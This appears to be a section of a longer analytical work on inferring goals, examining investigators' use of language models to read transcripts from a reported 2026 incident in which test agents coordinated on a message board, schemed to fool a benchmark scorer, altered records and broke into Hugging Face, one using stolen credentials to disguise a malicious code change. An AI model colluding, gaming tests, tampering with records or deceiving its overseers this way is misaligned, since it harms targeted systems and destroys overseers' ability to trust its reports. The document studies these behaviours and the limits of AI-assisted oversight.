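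## Field use: reading the transcripts of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planted a joint goal in these agents, so investigators had no known answer to check their conclusions against. They worked out the group's goal mostly by having a language model read the transcripts.

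### How the group formed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent gets a target program with one known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the vulnerability doesn't lead to the flag.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. According to METR, some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of these agents began leaving messages for others on a system they could all access. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on this message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

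Within hours of the first message, the group could produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. An observer can make sense of what they did next only by attributing this false belief to them, as with Sally's trip to the basket.

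### Six days and twelve sweeps

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and eventually about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. It also gave them free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript.

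The 285 or so transcripts available on the investigators' second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the final set, the investigators had AI agents trace 100 random messages back to their authors, and the agents found a likely author for 99 of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It went through the whole set of transcripts twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time. For example, it looked once for agents taking part in the attack, once for agents helping others without any clear benefit to their own task, and once for agents thinking about alerting a human. Sol read each transcript in sections, and for each section it listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, explained what was happening in them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

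After each sweep, a follow-up agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It also went back to some of the transcripts, and sometimes sent further agents to read one in full. It then reported how common the behaviour was and described the best examples.

People read many of the messages themselves, and passages from many of the transcripts. An AI agent picked most of these passages, OpenAI's researchers supplied others, and people chose a few at random. By reading a passage the agent picked, people can check whether it supports the agent's claim, but not whether the agent skipped a better passage that contradicts the claim.

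The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could read. The investigators had little time for the results of the sweeps on large joint projects and team structures, which bear most directly on whether the group had a joint goal. Instead, they reconstructed the group's projects largely by tracing messages to the agents in the group that had written and read them.

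### Answers, the scorer or each other

The attack has at least three plausible explanations: the agents wanted to get answers to their tasks, to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, or to help each other.

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions and attacked it to solve their tasks. METR concluded that learning about the scorer was the more important motive. The two accounts are not fully independent, because METR's investigation informed OpenAI's. They are also compatible if the goal is described more broadly as passing the test, since an agent might want either the answer or the scorer's code for that purpose. Rajcic and Søgaard raised this problem of how finely to specify a goal with their example of the mouse and its cheese.

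The investigation's analysis of motives came closest to using a zero-shot reader. AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and gave each one every label that seemed to apply.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
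| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help peers or the collective | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have received both of the top two labels, so the labels barely separate the two main explanations. With only one primary motive allowed per agent, the label was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The second category is a mixture, because a record of another agent's attempt could contain a solution or show how the scorer had judged that attempt. METR says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had time to inspect the labels carefully.

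What the agents already had is better evidence, because an agent that can produce its own flag has no need to steal it. Many agents were also confident that their task was impossible, and if they were right, there was no legitimate solution to find. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board was aimed at making a cheat look legitimate.

I find this fairly convincing against the simplest explanation, that the agents broke in to copy the flags. It's less convincing against the idea that some agents wanted a worked solution, because an agent that believed in the transcript check would have had good reason to want one if its task was possible.

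Some agents may not have had such a specific goal. METR found that many had no clear explanation of how the attack would help and only hoped to find something interesting. One agent, which became a leading coordinator of the attack, reasoned that it might find logs from earlier attempts at its own task, and that even logs of failed attempts might contain new ideas. It added that it had a large budget and could help others. This reasoning fits all three explanations.

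The uncertainty is easy to lose in retelling. METR wrote only that the scorer *seemed* to matter more, but the software developer Simon Willison, recommending the investigation to his readers, summarised the finding as "wasn't about stealing the answers" (Willison, 2026).

### Agents that risked their own task

Helping peers has the lowest count in the table, but the labels cover only the agents' reasons for joining the attack. Elsewhere in the transcripts, METR found what it calls self-risking experiments, in which an agent endangers its own task to learn something others can use. In some, an agent near the end of its run arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after it submitted its work. Submitting ended the run, so the agent would never see the result.

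If 1,200 agents each wanted only to fool the scorer on their own task, they might still swap tips, since each could expect something in return. But they would have no reason to give up their own chance of success for information that arrives after they have stopped running. Agents with a joint goal might, because the outcome they care about doesn't depend on their own run.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much the agent gave up by volunteering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing is worth 4 units to an agent and the experiment is worth 4 units to the group. An agent with a 50% chance of passing gives up an expected 2 units by volunteering. Volunteering is then 2 units worse than carrying on if the agent cares only about its own task, and 2 units better if it also counts the group's benefit. With β = 1, the agent volunteers with probability 0.12 in the first case and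 0.88 in the second, so seeing it volunteer raises the probability of a joint goal from 50% to 88%.

An agent that is certain to fail at its own task loses nothing by volunteering. If it cares only about that task, it is indifferent and volunteers with probability 0.5, rising to 0.98 if it also cares about the group. Seeing it volunteer therefore raises the probability of a joint goal only to 66%.

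Many of the real volunteers were closer to this second case. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left and pressured agents that expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed leaving something behind to report on the scorer set up its own experiment, but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. The agents seem to have weighed the group's interests against their own, and didn't always put the group first.

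Obedience could also explain some of the sacrifices. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from the board as instructions. One volunteer reasoned that it "should obey collective". Obedience is a weaker explanation for help that nobody requested, and METR reports that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. The investigators also noticed no free-riding, where an agent benefits from the others' work while contributing only to its own.

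At least once, agents on the board adjusted their plans to each other, as Bratman's account of shared intention requires. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents to approve or veto the idea. One of them vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But inviting vetoes could also be a formality. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

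The evidence for a joint goal is therefore good, but it doesn't apply equally to every agent. Some agents joined the effort to fool the scorer but never took part in the attack. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board around the time of the attack, and over 90% of them joined it. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Saying that "the group wanted to break into Hugging Face" is accurate for most of these agents, although they wanted it as a means to something else, and false for some.

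### Where the reader went wrong

METR reports several mistakes by the AI agents it used in the investigation. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also asked an agent to look for anything interesting, and many of its claims didn't hold up when checked.

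On the second visit, an AI agent tried to find out who wrote 15 messages about the attack and succeeded for three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and succeeded for six.

The readers also had trouble telling goals apart. The investigators used a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages by project. It was so unreliable at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with records that the investigators merged the two categories. The definition of a behaviour could also change the result a lot. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents were counted as interested in tampering with transcripts, compared with about 50% under earlier, looser definitions. Part of that gap arose because the looser definitions also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer.

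Some of the records were incomplete, and the agents had altered others. The first sweep for deception missed the alterations. The investigators found examples while following up its results, then added a sweep for altered records, which found many more. Even that sweep missed a case they already knew about. A reader's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen, especially if nobody asked about it specifically.

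METR's most worrying observation for goal attribution is that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and described it as something harmless. The first AI agent to write up the episode never spelled out that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

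The second reader treated the group's approval as if it made the action legitimate. In the software example, this would be like excusing B for deleting the tests because C had agreed. C's agreement is good evidence that the two are working together, but it is irrelevant to whether the company wanted the tests deleted. METR worried that its examples might make the agents' reasoning look too charitable or their coordination look more impressive than it was.

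GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, may also have been deceptive. It took part in the attack, and METR points out that reading about agents colluding might make a model more inclined to collude. The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

The evidence can't settle whether the charitable readings arose because the reader was related to the agents, as the circularity argument would suggest. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most were not copies of the reader. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to Sol, but models of similar size don't necessarily share a base model. A model might also adopt the perspective of any agent whose reasoning it reads at length, whoever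 developed it. Testing these explanations would require giving the same transcripts to a reader from another company.

### Why the investigators used it anyway

Three people had six days for the investigation, and METR says that a similar one in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If they averaged only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and 130,000 hours for all 1,300, or about 65 years of full-time work.

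This is a strong argument for using a language model to search the record, but a weaker one for relying on its conclusions about motives. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written better-calibrated reports. People could also have checked a sample of the model's labels without reading everything. For 30 of the 100 agents in the table, they could have read the passages around the moment each agent joined and chosen labels without seeing the model's. If they had agreed with the model on 27 of the 30, the agreement rate for similar agents would probably be between 73% and 98%. This check would have been useful, although people and the model can make the same mistake.

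The investigation's time limits came partly from its arrangement with OpenAI. The company set the dates in scope, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under study as 7 to 13 July. The two sides agreed on the seven questions to investigate. OpenAI extended the original two-day visit twice and provided more data when the investigators asked for it. With several months, the investigators could have checked far more of the reader's work by hand, though still only a small part of the record.

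### What an explicit inverse planner would have needed

No one could have run a full inverse planner on this incident. Someone would first have had to describe each agent's situation at each step, including which of the 70,000 messages and files it had seen. The agents could also run almost any command on a computer, so there was no short list of alternatives to compare their choices with.

The planner would also have had to include the agents' false belief about the scorer. If it used OpenAI's real scoring rule, it would predict that any agent with a flag submits it immediately. Days of further work would then look grossly irrational, or like evidence of some goal other than passing the test. To avoid this, the observer would have to infer each agent's beliefs about the scorer as well as its goal.

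Bayesian inference also needs a model of how the agents plan. That model would have to be able to come up with the same research projects as the agents, so in practice it would be another language model. The obvious candidate is the research model behind 95% of the agents, but OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off research access. The investigators therefore couldn't query it at all, which meant they couldn't give it known goals, observe its behavior and fit β to the results. They could have done this with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it's unclear how well the results would carry over.

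The number of possible groups also rules out an exhaustive calculation. Even just asking which of 1,200 agents belong to a single team gives 2^1,200 possible answers, a number with 362 digits. Allowing for rival teams, changes of membership or different goals would add more.

A much smaller calculation might have been possible. An investigator could pick out the moments when a recruiter asked an agent to volunteer, and estimate how likely the agent would be to agree if it cared only about its own task, if it was following instructions, or if it shared the group's goal. A language model could supply these likelihoods, as in the hybrid observers. The agents' remaining budget and their expectation of failing would be explicit inputs, so a sceptic could change either and see how the conclusion changed. But the volunteers had read many of the same messages, so treating each one as independent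 evidence would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

### One case without a known answer

Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so the AI agents estimated when each one happened. OpenAI looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within seconds or a few minutes. Nobody could look up the motive behind an action to check it in the same way.

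The investigators formed their own judgment largely from passages that the reader had selected and summarised, so their agreement with the reader is not fully independent confirmation. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence than their public messages, and a search for agents manipulating that reasoning to fool the scorer found none. But the reasoning is still behaviour that needs explaining, and GPT-5.6 Sol, itself a language model, ran the search.

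Even if OpenAI proved that the agents had been after the scorer, this would add only one correct answer to the reader's record. A coin toss between "answers" and "scorer" would have had a 50% chance of being right too. The 100 agents in the table don't count as 100 separate tests, because they were on the same board and reacted to the same discoveries.

The incident also provides no way to measure false alarms. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board or shown signs of taking part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in these experiments never appeared on the board. Nobody tested how often the reader would report a joint plan in comparable transcripts from agents that had worked alone.
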